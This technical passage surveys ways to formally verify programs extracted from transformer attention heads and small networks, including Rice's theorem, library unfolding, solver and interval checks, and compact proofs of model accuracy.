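| B-RASP | yes, but may need memory exponential in the program's size |
| C-RASP | no |
| Python | no |

### Python

Henry Rice proved in 1953 that if a question about what a program computes is non-trivial, no algorithm can answer it for every program in a general-purpose language. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a Python function returns the attention map of a previous-token head. For any program Q, we could write a function that runs Q, ignores the result, and then returns that map. The function would return the map exactly when Q stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936.

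Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but researchers can still prove things about a particular one. *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (Arnania, Kobaladze and Sanikidze, 2025) gives the example of CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the compiled code preserves the meaning of the original. A Python function for an attention head should be much easier to verify than a compiler, since it probably consists mostly of loops over the tokens of a finite sentence.

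Some properties of a program can be proved without analyzing most of its code. The prompt that Hayes and colleagues published requires that every row of the attention map sum to 1 and that no token attend to a later one, and it offers helper functions for both. If a program ends by removing attention to later tokens and then rescaling each row, a proof about these two steps is enough to show that it meets both requirements, as long as every row has some attention left to rescale. The order matters because if a row gives 0.5 to an earlier token and 0.5 to a later one, rescaling first and then removing attention to the later token leaves a row that sums to 0.5.

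### Libraries and the cost of unfolding

A learned library has the same guarantees as its base language, because any program that uses it unfolds into a base-language program. If an algorithm can compare any two programs in the base language, it can also compare programs that use the library. The price is size. Consider a chain of functions in which each adds two copies of the one before:

- g₁(x) = x + x
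- g₂(x) = g₁(x) + g₁(x)
- g₃(x) = g₂(x) + g₂(x), and so on

The right-hand sides of the first ten definitions have 48 symbols in total, not counting brackets, but g₁₀(x) unfolds to 1,024 copies of x, and g₂₀(x) to more than a million. Bergsträßer and colleagues describe this as a general trade-off, in which programs tend to be harder to check in languages that can express things more compactly, because the checker may have to expand them.

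We can avoid the expansion by proving a fact about each function once. We first show that g₁(x) = 2x. We can then show that g₂(x) = 2x + 2x = 4x without looking inside g₁ again. After ten short steps, we have g₁₀(x) = 1,024x.

This works only if each fact is strong enough for the functions that depend on it. DreamCoder's sorting program uses "nth largest", which uses "maximum". Suppose we prove only that "maximum" returns a number at least as large as every item in the list. A function that always returned some huge number could also satisfy this, so we can't conclude that the sorting program returns the original items. We also need to prove that "maximum" returns an item from the list.

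A library can make some proofs easier than they are in the base language. In one experiment, DreamCoder started with general recursion, which allows programs that run forever. But once someone has proved that the learned function "fold" always stops on a finite list when the function it applies does, any program built only from fold and other operations that stop will also stop on finite lists. This would not work for every learned function, since "unfold" can keep adding to its list forever.

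### Learned components, names and comments

Code from a language model can depend on software that is much harder to analyze than the code. Hayes and colleagues let Claude use spaCy, whose standard English models include a parser trained on annotated text. If a program calls this parser to find the subject of a sentence, the explanation of one neural network contains another neural network. We can prove that the program attends to whatever word the parser labels as the subject, but not that the parser is right. A different version of the parser could also change the program's output even if the program's code stays the same. Researchers should therefore list these components, record their versions, and replace them with explicit rules where possible.

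Names and comments are also outside the proof, so a provably correct program can still have a wrong description. LILO, for example, wrote wrong descriptions for some of the functions it documented. Claude based its six categories of attention programs on their docstrings, the short descriptions at the top of each function. Hayes and colleagues checked whether these categories corresponded to clearly different attention patterns. They required the average patterns of any two categories to have an overlap below 0.4, and none of the three models they checked met this requirement. They also warn that programs in the category for attention to the first token may behave quite differently on other tokens.

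One remedy is to turn a comment into a formal statement and prove it. The comment "attends to the previous token" could become "for every position after the first, the largest entry in its row is the one for the previous position".

### Proofs written by language models

Language models can do much of the work of writing proofs. LEGO-Prover used them to write proofs for Isabelle, and newer models can write much longer ones. Because a proof checker verifies every step, nobody has to trust the model that wrote the proof. But people still have to check that the theorem states what they want to know. For example, a program that always returns an empty list also always returns an ordered list, so the specification for a sorting program must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Arnania and colleagues note that writing a complete specification is often as hard as writing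 the program. If a language model writes both the specification and the proof, it may produce a specification that is easy to satisfy.

For a network trained to sort or add, the task provides a specification. An attention head in a language model has no such independent standard. A program that describes the head is correct if it does what the head does, so the specification has to come from the network.

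### Searching for a disagreement

For a small network, a solver can search for an input on which the network and a program disagree. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) does this by giving the solver formulas for a circuit and a program. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the two agree on every input under consideration. However, the solver works with exact numbers, while the real network rounds at every step, so the proof covers an idealized copy. When a circuit is too hard to encode, the solver can check a simpler substitute, but the proof then applies only to the substitute.

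Hara and Watanabe calculate with intervals instead of listing every input. In one of their networks, which decides whether a person has a father, the output lies between −8.4355 and −8.4354 for anyone without a father and between 15.3924 and 15.3925 for anyone with one. A negative output means "no", so the network answers correctly for every possible family. Families can be any size, but the network caps the totals it computes. Once a total reaches the cap, adding more relatives doesn't change it, so a finite number of cases covers every family.

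For networks with continuous inputs, such as images, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2026) run a network and one of its circuits on the same input. A verifier then tries to prove that the two outputs stay within a chosen distance of each other for every image in a region. This resembles the product construction, but with ranges of numbers instead of pairs of states. In their experiments on small vision networks, circuits chosen by testing sample images could stop matching the network after tiny changes to the image.

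All of these proofs concern outputs, so they don't show whether the program's intermediate values match the network's. A proof about interchange interventions would have to cover ordered pairs of inputs, and a million inputs give a trillion such pairs.

### How an explanation can shorten a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether understanding a network makes it easier to prove something about it. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to return the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The transformers' average accuracy was 99.92%.

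The networks have only 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, so running a network on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but this takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) operations. To find a shorter proof, the researchers first worked out how the networks solve the task. The head attends more to larger numbers, then copies the numbers it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4.

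Each proof combines a general argument with a calculation on a particular network's weights. The argument shows that the result of the calculation is never higher than the network's true accuracy. The researchers measure the length of the proof by the number of operations in the calculation.

| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy proved | Dimensions left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
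| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |

The last column counts the free parameters needed to describe the network's behavior if the explanation is correct.

The cubic proof works because attention produces a weighted average. For the input (5, 20, 9, 12), the largest number is 20 and the last is 12. If the network is right on every input made up of 20, 12 and at most one of the other two numbers, it must also be right on the original. The number of cases to check therefore grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of the fourth power. This proof uses about 4 million times fewer operations than running every input, but it is less accurate because it counts an input as wrong if any of the simpler cases fails.

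The sub-cubic proofs avoid checking combinations of three numbers. They calculate the worst case for different parts of the network separately, which can be far too pessimistic. Suppose two parts contribute 10 and 0 when y = 0, and 0 and 10 when y = 1. The total is always 10, but adding the two minimums gives 0. To reduce this problem, the proofs move the average effect of y from one part to the other before taking the minimums, which gives the correct total in this example. Without this step, the proved accuracy falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

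The general argument here holds for any weights, so a mistaken explanation weakens the bound but cannot make the theorem false. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore describes compact proofs as a way to judge how accurate and simple mechanistic explanations are.

The same method could test an extracted program. In this task, the one-line program `max(t)` always outputs the correct answer, so the table gives lower bounds on how often the network's answer matches that program's. Gross and colleagues allow any scoring function, so for other tasks researchers could score the network against a program's answers instead of the correct ones.

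The general argument also needs to be proved only once for each architecture, and only the calculation has to be repeated for each network. A library function could perhaps come with such an argument. For the previous-token fetch, the calculation could give an upper limit on how much attention a head ever puts on other tokens.

### Small errors that add up

The main obstacle to a proof is the part of the network that the explanation leaves out. Suppose 100 small errors can each change the result by 0.01 in either direction. If their signs are random, they typically add up to about 0.1, but a proof that uses no information about the signs must allow for a total of 1.

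Gross and colleagues ran into this problem with the table of attention scores. One pattern, in which the score depends only on the size of the number, is about 620 times stronger than the next strongest. Replacing the table with this pattern causes little error. But the table is a product of several matrices, and simplifying each matrix separately leaves a small error in each. In the worst case, these errors combine to be orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so a proof that allows for the worst case shows nothing useful. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice.

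*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) reports some progress since then. For networks that learned group operations, a type of algebra, a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues showed that a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound without a longer proof. But researchers still had to write each proof by hand. The 2026 paper replaces this with a general recipe based on a crosscoder, a tool that describes the activations of many layers with one shared set of features. The error in layer l satisfies

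εₗ ≤ Kₗ × εₗ₋₁ + new error in layer l,

where Kₗ is the most that layer l can magnify a difference in its input. If every layer can triple an error, an error of 0.001 could grow to 59 after ten layers. The resulting bounds were informative within a single MLP layer but not for a whole model, even though the main experiments used a small language model that writes children's stories.

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) also work one layer at a time. They use a verifier to prove a limit on how much parts of a language model can differ from the simpler networks trained to stand in for them. The limit applies to a region around each sentence that includes versions with synonyms. For GPT-2, the difference was larger in later layers. Training a stand-in specifically for verification reduced the proved limit by about 90% in the layer they tested, but only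 two or three of its 20 most active features were guaranteed to stay in the top 20. Some of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, whose next-token prediction changed in 21% of cases when a single word was replaced by a synonym.

*BlockCert* (2025) gives a weaker guarantee. It attaches a certificate to an extracted replacement for a transformer block, recording how closely the replacement matches the block on a particular dataset. Anyone can recheck the certificate automatically, which makes the measurements easier to trust, but they don't guarantee how closely the two match on inputs outside the dataset.
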